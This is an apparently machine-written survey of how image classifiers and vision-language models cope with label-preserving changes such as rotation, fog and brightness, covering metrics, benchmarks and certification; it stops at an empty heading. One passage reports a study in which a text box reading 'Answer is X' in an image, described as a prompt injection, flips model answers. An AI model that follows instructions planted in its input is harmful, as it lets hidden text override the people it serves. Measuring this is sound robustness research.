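# Robustness of Vision Models to Natural Changes That Leave the Correct Label Unchanged

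## What a label-preserving transformation is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 30". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train them on many pictures with known labels, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match those labels. A trained network can do very well on pictures like those it was trained on but much worse on pictures taken in different weather, in different light or from a different angle. Researchers who study robustness to natural changes try to describe such changes precisely enough to measure and reduce the loss of accuracy.

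*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) illustrates the problem with two pictures of one traffic sign, the first taken on a sunny day and the second in a snowstorm. The correct label is the same for both. Calling a classifier robust to this difference could mean that it labels the snowy sign correctly, or that it gives the same answer in snow as in sun, right or wrong. It could also mean that the classifier is as accurate over a whole winter as over a summer, or that no amount of snow within some range can cause an error. General definitions don't settle which meaning applies. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes robustness as a network's ability to keep its performance reliable, stable and consistent for specified inputs. It counts lighting, weather and sensor differences among the conditions a vision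 system has to handle, but someone still has to specify the inputs.

### The relation between two images

Saying that two pictures have the same correct label requires a source of correct labels. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume a label oracle, a function O that returns the true label of any image x, or ⊥ if x has no label. For handwritten digits, they think of the oracle as people who either name the digit in an image or reject the image. Nobody can run this function, so experiments have to use a panel of people instead.

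The "no label" answer matters because some natural changes hide what people need to see to label an image. If snow covers the number on a speed limit sign, nobody could tell from the photograph which speed limit it shows, so O(x) = ⊥. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that people agree on the labels of many images that would never appear in a given dataset. A snowy sign with a legible number is one example for a dataset collected in summer.

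The relation itself takes three steps. Take an image x and pick a nuisance parameter δ, the quantity that varies but should not affect the answer, from an allowed range Δ. A transformation G then produces the changed image:

x' = G(x, δ)

For snow, a small δ might give a dusting and a large one a blizzard. For rotation, δ is an angle, and G turns the picture by that angle. Robey and colleagues also give an example using images of handwritten digits, where G replaces every nearly black pixel with a chosen background colour and δ is that colour. This G fits in five lines of code, but nobody has a formula that short for snow.

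All the images that G can make from x form its transformation set:

S(x) = { G(x, δ) : δ ∈ Δ }

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe this set informally as the examples that count as equivalent to x. The transformation is label-preserving if, for every image x that has a label,

O(x') = O(x) for every x' in S(x).

Whether a transformation preserves labels depends on both G and Δ. For example, the same snow program can preserve labels up to some snow density but not beyond it.

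### From pairs of images to shifted datasets

Developers usually encounter the problem as a distribution shift, meaning that the images a model receives in use have different statistics from the images it was trained on. Transforming single images can produce such a shift. If x is drawn at random from the sunny photographs, δ is also drawn at random, and each G(x, δ) keeps the label of x, the resulting images follow a new distribution, called the push-forward of the original one under G. This distribution depends on both G and how often each δ occurs, so the same snow program can produce different datasets for a mild winter and a hard one.

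*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) uses this construction to separate two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the images differ between datasets but the probability of each label given the image stays the same. In the paper's running example, microscope images of cells from several hospitals vary in stain and lighting, neither of which affects whether a cell is cancerous. Under concept shift, the relationship between image and label changes. For example, when digits are coloured according to their labels, the relationship between colour and digit can differ between datasets. The transformation G(x, δ) takes only the image and the nuisance parameter as inputs, so it describes covariate shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption.

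A map G from one distribution of inputs to another need not preserve labels. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) recall a theorem of Brenier that, under mild conditions, some map carries any given distribution of inputs onto any other. So a map from sunny photographs to snowy ones almost always exists, but it might turn stop signs into speed limit signs. Only the condition O(x') = O(x) rules such maps out.

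### Average and worst case

Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of x, and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Average robustness is then low average loss when image and change both come up at random:

Average(f) = E[ ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y) ], over random (x, y) and random δ

Worst-case robustness looks at the hardest member of each transformation set:

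Worst(f) = E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y) ], over random (x, y)

Robey and colleagues train networks to make the worst-case quantity small. Montasser and colleagues put the maximum outside the average instead, so that a single δ has to serve for the whole dataset:

Shared(f) = max over δ ∈ Δ of E[ ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y) ], over random (x, y)

They compare this to an attacker who must commit to a transformation before seeing any of the images. The quantity is also natural for weather, even without an attacker, because everyone in a town drives through the same snowfall. Average(f) is always at most Shared(f), which is at most Worst(f). A report of "robust accuracy" is hard to use if it doesn't specify which of the three it refers to.

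The kind of transformation also affects how much training data a learner needs. Montasser and colleagues prove a bound on the number of examples for the shared worst case. The complexity term in that bound is no larger than in ordinary learning if G is linear in the pixel values, as rotation, translation and masking are, and the classifier begins with a linear layer, as common neural networks do. If G is itself a neural network, the bound also grows with the size of that network.

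### Why snow does not fit in a norm ball

Much of the theory of robust classifiers grew out of one special case. Researchers found that they could make a network fail by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see, and they modelled the change as addition:

G(x, δ) = x + δ, with Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here δ has one entry for each pixel value, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures its overall size. Under the maximum norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The set S(x) is then a ball of radius ε around x, hence the name norm ball. Tramèr and colleagues state the underlying assumption, again O(x') = O(x), and show that it can fail at radii commonly used for handwritten digits.

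Snow does not fit a model that treats label-preserving changes as a small ball around the original picture, with distance measured by the largest change in any pixel. Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A flake in front of a dark pixel may raise the pixel's value from 0.1 to 0.95, so a ball that contains the snowy picture needs a radius of at least 0.85. But a uniformly grey picture, with every value at 0.5, lies within 0.5 of every possible picture, so the same ball also contains a picture that shows no object.

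A small change in viewpoint can also change pixel values a lot. When the camera moves a step to the side, the edges of the sign shift by a few pixels, and many pixels along them switch between red and sky, changing as much as the picture's contrast allows. The set S(x) also differs in shape from a norm ball. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the norm ball extends in all of those directions, whereas rotation has one parameter. Robey and colleagues expect the nuisance parameter to have far fewer dimensions than the image for many natural changes. S(x) is then a thin surface that can extend far from x, so a ball of any radius fits it badly.

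### Being right and staying the same

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as two requirements that a program can check. Correctness preservation means that the model is at least as accurate on the transformed images as on the originals, and checking it requires correct labels. Prediction preservation means that the model gives the transformed image x' the same prediction as the original x. Checking this requires no labels, so a car maker could use unlabelled road footage. The paper requires only that the share of predictions preserved over the whole range of changes that people tolerate be no lower than the share preserved under the smallest changes.

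The literature on adversarial examples often fails to distinguish these two similar requirements. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the definitions by what they compare with the model's answer on the changed image, f(x'): its answer on the original, f(x); the original's correct label, O(x); or the changed image's correct label, O(x'). The paper argues for O(x'), because only that comparison guarantees that the model is wrong about the changed image whenever an error is counted. The three definitions sometimes gave significantly different robustness bounds on a textbook learning problem where the target is a logical "and" of some input bits.

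O(x') is usually unknown because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, people have labelled the original images but not the altered ones. If O(x') = O(x), a tester can reuse the old label and generate as many test images as computing power allows. If the model also classified x correctly, all three comparisons agree. If O(x') differs from O(x), a test that reuses the old label marks correct answers as mistakes, and the tester can't detect this from the score.

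A model that preserves its prediction for every x and every δ is invariant:

f(G(x, δ)) = f(x)

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* proves that if the transformation preserves labels, the worst-case problem for invariant classifiers reduces to ordinary accuracy on the original images, because the choice of δ doesn't affect their predictions. An invariant model that correctly classifies 80% of signs in sunny images also correctly classifies 80% of them with any permitted snow added. Invariance alone doesn't improve accuracy, since a program that answers "stop sign" to every picture is also invariant.

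For other outputs, staying the same would be a mistake. A detector draws a box around the sign, and if the picture shifts 20 pixels to the left, the box should shift with it. The property to ask for is equivariance:

f(G(x, δ)) = G'(f(x), δ)

where G' is the matching change of the output. Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, remark that the transformation may look different on the two sides, as it does here: G moves a whole picture and G' moves the corners of a box. Falling snow should leave the box where it is, so one detector may need equivariance to shifts and invariance to weather.

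### Why the relation runs one way and does not chain

Wong and Kolter's word "equivalent" suggests an equivalence relation, which is symmetric (if x' relates to x, then x relates to x') and transitive (if x'' relates to x' and x' relates to x, then x'' relates to x). Having the same label is an equivalence relation, but being a transformed version of another image often isn't, which limits what one can conclude from a test.

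Symmetry fails whenever a change destroys information. A fog program turns clear photographs into foggy ones, but no value of δ turns a foggy photograph back into a clear one. Worrall and Welling list occlusion and the shrinking of digital images among these one-way changes. Blurring by s and then by t is the same as blurring once by s + t, but no amount of blurring sharpens a picture. Such transformations form a semigroup rather than a group, because one can combine them but not undo them.

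Light fog cannot be reversed, but it preserves the label. Dense fog can turn a "30" sign and an "80" sign into the same grey disc. To satisfy the condition for both originals, the oracle would have to give that one image two labels. It should return ⊥ instead, so fog that dense must be excluded from Δ.

Transitivity fails for a different reason. On round blue signs, an arrow pointing up means "go straight ahead" and an arrow pointing right means "turn right". Suppose Δ allows rotations of up to 10 degrees. One such rotation never changes the meaning of a properly mounted sign in a photograph, but nine 10-degree clockwise rotations turn "go straight ahead" into "turn right". Similarly, darkening an image to 70% of its brightness once preserves the label, but doing so ten times leaves less than 3% of the light. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020)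 notes more generally that ordinary image changes do not form a group, because repeated darkening ends in black and a crop cannot be undone.

Since the last sign in the chain has a different label from the first, some step must have changed O. The assumption that O(x') = O(x) applied to upright signs in ordinary photographs, and from the second tilt onward G was acting on pictures it didn't cover. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) observes that a function strictly invariant to a set of transformations, on all inputs, is also invariant to every combination of them. A classifier perfectly invariant to 10-degree tilts would therefore have to give both arrow signs the same label. The paper uses the digits 6 and 9 as its example and proposes a weaker property, insensitivity, which means that a random transformation has only a small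 probability of changing the output by a large amount. For most natural changes, something like insensitivity is the realistic goal, over a limited Δ and for the kinds of images people actually take.

### A worked example

Suppose we give a classifier ten photographs of traffic signs, each at its original brightness and at three other levels: dim (70% of the original), dark (40%) and bright (150%). People can read the sign in every version, so the correct label never changes. The results are invented.

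| Photographs | As taken | Dim | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 7 | correct | correct | wrong | correct |
| 8 | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | same wrong answer | same wrong answer | correct |
| Correct out of ten | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The model labels 8 of the 10 originals correctly, or 80%, and 8 + 7 + 9 = 24 of the 30 altered pictures, also 80%. Correctness preservation holds, and a tester who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that brightness does not affect this model.

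By the standard of Hu and colleagues, the model fails prediction preservation. It keeps its original answer on 26 of the 30 altered pictures, or 87%, including all ten at the dim level, the smallest of the three changes. Four of those 26 answers are wrong. Of the four answers that change, two are new errors, on photographs 7 and 8, and two are corrections, on 9 and 10, so average accuracy stays the same.

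Worst-case accuracy is lower still. If one brightness level applies to all ten photographs, the hardest level is dark, with 70% correct. If each photograph gets the level that is hardest for it, the model is correct on only photographs 1 to 6, so accuracy is 60%. The same forty answers therefore support figures of 80%, 87%, 70% and 60%, any of which could appear in a paper as "robustness".

Hu and colleagues report a small real case of the same pattern. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, correctly classified one of three original photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness. For five of the six altered versions, it made the same prediction as it had for the original.

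### Where the relation comes from

The invented example assumed that people could read all thirty altered pictures and that multiplying pixel values is a fair imitation of dusk. Researchers disagree about how to justify assumptions like these. Some write G as a formula on pixels and choose Δ by hand. Others build the scene in three dimensions, move the sun or the camera, and render a new picture. Robey and colleagues, like Wong and Kolter, train a second network on photographs to imitate changes that nobody can write as a formula. Hu and colleagues set the limit of Δ by measuring how much change people tolerate. Another approach uses the task to specify how the correct output should change with the input. Some researchers don't use G at all and test on unaltered photographs taken in the snow.

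## Defining the changes by formulas on pixels

The most direct way to define G is as arithmetic on pixel values. Two laboratories that apply the same formula with the same δ to the same photograph get the same picture, and a few lines of code can alter a whole collection of labelled photographs. The method is also repeatable. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) rewrote all 15 image changes of a standard benchmark to run on graphics processors, and their models' accuracies came within 1% of those on the original versions.

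Researchers can also sometimes use the formula G to prove that a model's answer stays the same for every δ in a range, including values that nobody tested. A collection of photographs can't support such a guarantee, since it covers only the conditions in which the photographs were taken.

### Rotation, brightness, contrast and fog

Rotation and translation move pixels. If (0, 0) is the centre of the image, a rotation by θ followed by a shift of a pixels across and b pixels down sends the pixel at (u, v) to

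u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

Here δ consists of three numbers, θ, a and b. The new positions usually fall between the points of the pixel grid, so the program has to interpolate. The common bilinear method computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which most programs fill with black.

Brightness and contrast change the values of pixels and leave their positions alone. With values from 0 for black to 1 for white, simple versions are

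brightness: x' = x + b

contrast: x' = m + c(x − m)

where m is the average value of the image. A contrast factor c of 1 changes nothing, and a factor of 0 leaves a uniform grey. The program then clips any result below 0 or above 1, which can destroy information: with b = 0.3, every pixel that was brighter than 0.7 becomes the same white.

Fog needs a little physics. Part of the light from the scene reaches the camera, and the fog adds light of its own:

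x' = t·x + (1 − t)·A, with t = e^(−βd)

Here x is the scene light, A is the haze light, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. For example, suppose a speed limit sign has a white background of 0.9 and a black number of 0.1, and the haze is 0.8. If a quarter of the scene light gets through (t = 0.25), the background becomes 0.825 and the number 0.625. The difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, exactly by the factor t, so the formula can be used to predict how fast a sign fades as the fog thickens.

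Ordinary photographs don't record the distance d for each pixel, so pixel formulas for fog often leave it out. The most widely used fog program draws a random cloud texture over the picture, generated with the diamond-square algorithm. A distant lorry and a nearby sign can then get the same amount of fog, which would not happen on a real road.

### ImageNet-C

That fog program belongs to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 15 kinds of change, which they call corruptions:

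- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose types that are common in photography. Gaussian noise appears in low light, for example, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. They set the severity levels by hand, from negligible to "pulverizing". They discouraged training on the 15 test types and supplied four others, such as spatter on the lens, that developers could use to tune their models.

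The score compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption type c, let E(s, c) be the share of images that the model gets wrong at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest types from dominating the average. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on unaltered images at every severity, so that it measures how much accuracy a model loses.

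A model can do better than AlexNet on one score and worse on the other. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of clean images and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of images at the five levels of one corruption, while AlexNet misclassifies 45% of clean images and 60, 65, 75, 85 and 90% at the five levels. The model's CE is 300/375, or 80%, because it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on the corrupted images. Its relative score is (300 − 100)/(375 − 225), or 133%, because the corruption reduces its accuracy more than it reduces AlexNet's.

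The first results, now of historical interest, had this pattern. ResNet-50 cut AlexNet's error on clean images from 43.5% to 23.9% and had an mCE of 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent gain in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet came from better overall accuracy.

ImageNet-C measures average robustness and needs correct labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich define average robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by how often they occur in the world, but the mCE gives all 15 types equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures prediction preservation. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last, and the score measures how often the model's answer changes. When the scale of the picture varied, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring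 frames 15.6% of the time.

### Where recent models stand

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network trained on images without labels. With a simple linear classifier added, it reached an mCE of 19.6%, about a fifth of AlexNet's errors. In the same comparison, PEcore scored 22.7%, DINOv2 24.1% and SigLIP 2 30.0%. Accuracy on clean images no longer explains the differences. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on ordinary ImageNet photographs (89.1% against 88.4%), but its mCE was about 50% higher.

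It is less clear how well these scores measure robustness to changes that a model has not seen in training. In 2019, a network trained on ImageNet had seen few blurred or noisy pictures. Developers now train on billions of images from the web, many of them blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the web-scale dataset LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also compared the image statistics of the datasets using FID, a standard distance measure. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own set of six artificial distortions, such as mosaics of small pictures. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new set, though the best matched or beat the best human observers.

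How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. If a car maker wants to know whether a model can handle fog, it doesn't matter that the model learned from foggy pictures. But an ImageNet-C score is now weaker evidence of how a model will cope with unforeseen changes than it was in 2019.

A single corruption can still lower accuracy noticeably. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that frosted-glass blur lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by 9.4%. Frost lowered the accuracy on pictures of food of a classifier built on DINOv2 by 3.3%.

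### Searching for the worst rotation

An average over fixed settings can hide a setting at which the model fails. Since rotation and translation have only three parameters, a program can look for the worst one directly. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. They compared three ways of searching:

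- **Grid search** tries 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations per image.
- **Worst-of-10** tries ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- **Gradient search** starts at a random combination and takes 200 small steps in the direction that increases the model's loss.

They ran the searches on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour images (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. The figures are the percentages of images that ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly.

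| Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On ImageNet, one random change lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the worst change on the grid lowers it by about 45. Losing the edges of the picture doesn't explain the drop, because grid search still reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the whole picture in view.

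Gradient search is the standard tool for finding the worst change inside a norm ball, but for rotations and shifts it did worse than ten random guesses. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range, so a network can be right at two angles and wrong at one between them. A grid could miss such angles too, but *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tried a finer grid of 7,500 combinations in some experiments and found only slightly lower accuracies.

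Training against norm-ball changes did not help with rotation. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under grid search to 1.2%, from 26.0% for the ordinary network. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data worked well on MNIST but raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Engstrom and colleagues raised it to 52.8% by training on the worst of ten random changes to each picture, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Taking a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies of the picture raised it further to 56%.

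### Searching over chains of changes

People who edit photographs often apply several changes in a row. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, looked for the chains of edits that most reduce a model's accuracy. They used ordinary editing operations, such as changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and the strength of the red, green or blue channel. Counting each intensity separately gives 211 options, so there are about 9.4 million chains of three and more than 400 billion chains of five.

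Engstrom and colleagues picked the worst change for each image, which gives Worst(f), whereas Volpi and Murino applied the same chain of changes to the whole test set, which estimates Shared(f). They tested chains of three changes on 1,000 test images, using networks trained on MNIST that were 99.3% accurate on unaltered digits. The worst of 10,000 random chains reduced accuracy to 16.0%. They then used an evolutionary search, which keeps a small population of chains, favours the damaging ones, swaps parts between them and makes random alterations. This search reduced accuracy to 12.2% with only 1,000 evaluations. Accuracy stayed high under many of the random chains, so a tester who tried only a few would probably have missed the worst ones.

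Volpi and Murino state the condition O(x') = O(x) for the whole chain, but their search doesn't enforce it. They rely on mild operations and short chains instead, and they call an explicit constraint important future work. Without that constraint, the score of 12.2% could mean that the chain erased the digits, since guessing among ten digits would give 10%. This is unlikely, because networks trained on the damaging chains scored about 98% in the same kind of test. The information about the digit must therefore have survived, although this doesn't prove that a person could still read it.

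### A guaranteed range

A search can find failures, but it can't rule them out between the points it tries. Certification aims to do so, by proving that a model's answer stays the same for every δ in some range. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, start with transformations that compose additively:

G(G(x, γ), β) = G(x, γ + β)

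Ideal rotation has this property, since turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 is the same as turning it by 30. Contrast factors multiply, so their logarithms add, as long as no pixel gets clipped.

Fischer and colleagues build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g draws many values of β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, applies f to each G(x, β), and returns the most frequent class. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns G(x, β) to the top class A when β is drawn this way, and p_B the probability for the runner-up B.

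When g receives the changed picture G(x, γ) instead of x, it adds random noise β as before, so f classifies G(x, γ + β). The total change γ + β follows the same bell curve as β, but centred at γ. Changing the picture therefore only shifts the curve, and the remaining step is to work out how many votes A can lose when it shifts.

The answer depends on which values of δ lead f to answer A. Nobody knows these values exactly, so the proof assumes the least favourable case, in which they all lie on the side from which the curve moves away. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, A then keeps a probability of

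Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |γ|/σ)

and by the same reasoning B can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |γ|/σ)

Class A stays ahead as long as the first number exceeds the second. Since Φ is an increasing function, that holds whenever

|γ| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For rotation with noise of σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the range is 5 × 2.56, or about 12.8 degrees in either direction. At that angle both probabilities could be one half, so the proof no longer guarantees that the prediction stays the same. More noise would widen the range if the probabilities stayed the same, but f would have to recognise pictures rotated further, which usually lowers p_A.

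In practice, a program estimates the probabilities from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It applies to g, not f, and g has to run f many times for each picture. It guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same, whether or not that prediction is correct.

### When interpolation breaks the proof

On a real pixel grid, two rotations in a row don't give the same picture as one rotation by the total angle. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 interpolates and blurs the picture twice, while rotating by 30 degrees does so only once. Rotating back doesn't restore the original either. So g may be stable around the rotated picture it receives but not around the original, and the argument about the sliding curve fails.

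Fischer and colleagues treat the discrepancy as a small error in pixel values. They find a bound E on the size of the difference between rotating an image twice and rotating it once by the total angle. Inside the smoothed classifier, they then use another classifier whose output provably stays the same under any pixel change of size up to E. They obtain this inner classifier by adding random noise to the pixels. A norm ball describes snow badly, but it works well here because interpolation errors are small changes spread over many pixels.

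If the bound E has a small probability ρ of failing, the formula uses p_A − ρ in place of p_A and p_B + ρ in place of p_B. With ρ = 0.01, the 12.8 degrees in the example shrink to about 12.3.

Finding E is the hard part, because a deployed system receives only the rotated picture, not the original. Fischer and colleagues offer two main solutions. The one that needs less computation estimates E from training images, so the guarantee covers a new picture only with a certain probability. The stricter one computes upper and lower limits for each pixel of every original that could have produced the rotated picture, and takes the worst case over all of them. They report certified robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees for half of the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

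The repair has limits. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) covers changes whose parameters multiply, such as gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power. For scaling, it found that the average interpolation error on CIFAR-10 pictures was too large for the repair to give satisfactory accuracy. *GSmooth* (2022) extends certification to changes that don't compose at all, such as pixelation and most kinds of blur, but its certified accuracy is lower on these than on changes that compose. Learned transformations can also have guarantees, but these depend on how well the learned G matches the real change.

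### Vision-language models

Many recent systems answer questions about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested how often such answers change when the picture changes but its meaning does not. Most of their results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling could not change it. They ran the test four times, each time on 3,500 images.

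| Change to the picture | Trials in which the answer flipped |
|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 7.9% |
| Rotation | 12.2% |
| Empty text box | 4.3% |
| Box with random characters | 6.4% |
| Box with text such as "Answer is X" | 19.2% |

At least one of the changes flipped the answer for 37.6% of the images. This figure is much higher than most of the rates in the table because an image counts if any trial fails, much as in a worst-case test.

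The text boxes show why the choice of G needs care. Only the boxes without an instruction resemble a nuisance like dirt on a lens. A box that names an answer does not change the scene, but it also gives the model an instruction, and Wani and colleagues interpret it as a prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in the input. Comparing the three boxes shows that covering part of the picture accounts for a flip rate of 4.3%, and that the readable instruction raises it to 19.2%.

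Shifting the picture turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. For rotation, the counts were 390 and 262. Comparing average accuracy would hide most of this instability, as it did in the invented example with brightness. Larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured accuracy instead of flips, testing 11 open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of change. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the picture, nine of the models answered 85 to 91% of questions correctly when the pictures were unchanged. Enlarging the picture by resampling caused the largest losses, up to 34 percentage points. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. The blur did more damage at its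 mildest setting than at stronger ones. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this pattern arises because the models cut a picture into small patches, and blur and resampling disrupt the contents of those patches but changes in brightness don't.

Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. Part of these losses may come from the test rather than the models, because the test reuses the original answer even when the transformation has changed the correct one. A flip changes the answer to a question about what is above or below, and inversion changes the answer to a question about colour, though both can leave a label such as "dog" correct.

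Better training on geometric changes has so far brought small gains on average. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that a model may give the same answer when a picture is flipped but switch to relying on irrelevant parts of it. Their method first searches for a small set of regions that is enough to support the model's prediction. It then trains the model to rely on the matching regions, in the same order, when the picture is flipped. The aim is to make the evidence equivariant while keeping the answer invariant. Accuracy on transformed ImageNet pictures rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for the newer ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by at most 0.30 points.

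### Who picks the severities

All these results depend on choices that designers made by hand, such as including frosted glass in ImageNet-C, limiting rotation to 30 degrees and counting a given density of fog as level 3. Different choices would give different scores and perhaps a different ranking of models.

The levels also aren't comparable across types. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor and transmission faults to four ImageNet-C corruptions and tries to match their severities using two standard measures of how much an altered picture differs from the original. Even then, level 5 of the new faults was often harsher than level 5 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Matching the levels by eye would not make them equally difficult either, because Saxena and colleagues found that a change that looks severe to a person may barely affect a model.

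The best reply is that readers can inspect a choice that is written down. A critic can change one number in a formula and measure the effect. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because that level alters the images too drastically, but anyone who disagrees can test models on it. Collecting real photographs also involves choices about which towns, cameras and winters to include, and these are harder to find and vary.

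This kind of inspection cannot settle every question. The most severe occlusion in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* covers exactly 30% of the picture, but whether the object is still recognisable depends on where the patch falls. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out.

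## Defining the changes in the three-dimensional scene

Pixel formulas for fog often ignore how far away things are. The error goes away if the change applies to the scene in front of the camera instead of to the picture. In this approach, an image is a rendering of a scene:

x = R(s, v)

Here s stands for the objects, with their shapes and surfaces, v for the camera position and the lights, and R for the process, optical or computed, that turns them into a picture. Two images x and x' are related if they show the same objects under a different camera or light:

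x = R(s, v) and x' = R(s, v'), with v and v' both in an allowed range

The main argument for defining the changes in the scene is that the label belongs to the object, so a stop sign remains a stop sign while a car drives past it. Shadows and perspective also follow from the scene's geometry, so nobody has to imitate them. The nuisance parameter is a physical quantity, which makes its allowed range easier to justify. For example, a car maker can measure the angles at which cars pass signs, but it has no similar measurement for deciding how much to stretch the contrast of a picture.

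### Why one photograph is not enough

The transformations in the previous section had the form x' = G(x, δ), which computes the new picture from the old one. No such G exists for a change of viewpoint. A mug with its handle turned away can look exactly like a cup without a handle. After a quarter turn, only the mug's picture should show a handle, so G would have to return two different results for the same input. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that a single image gives no explicit mapping for a 3D viewpoint change, and they compute the new view from a model of the object instead.

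The transformations are therefore defined on the scene rather than on the picture. Unlike fog, a change of viewpoint can be reversed, since the camera can move back. But the relation between two pictures that could show the same object is still not transitive. A picture of the mug with its handle showing is related to one with the handle hidden. That second picture could equally be of the cup, so it is also related to every other view of the cup. Two changes of viewpoint, each of which keeps the object the same, can connect a picture of a mug to a picture of a cup.

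### Producing the pairs

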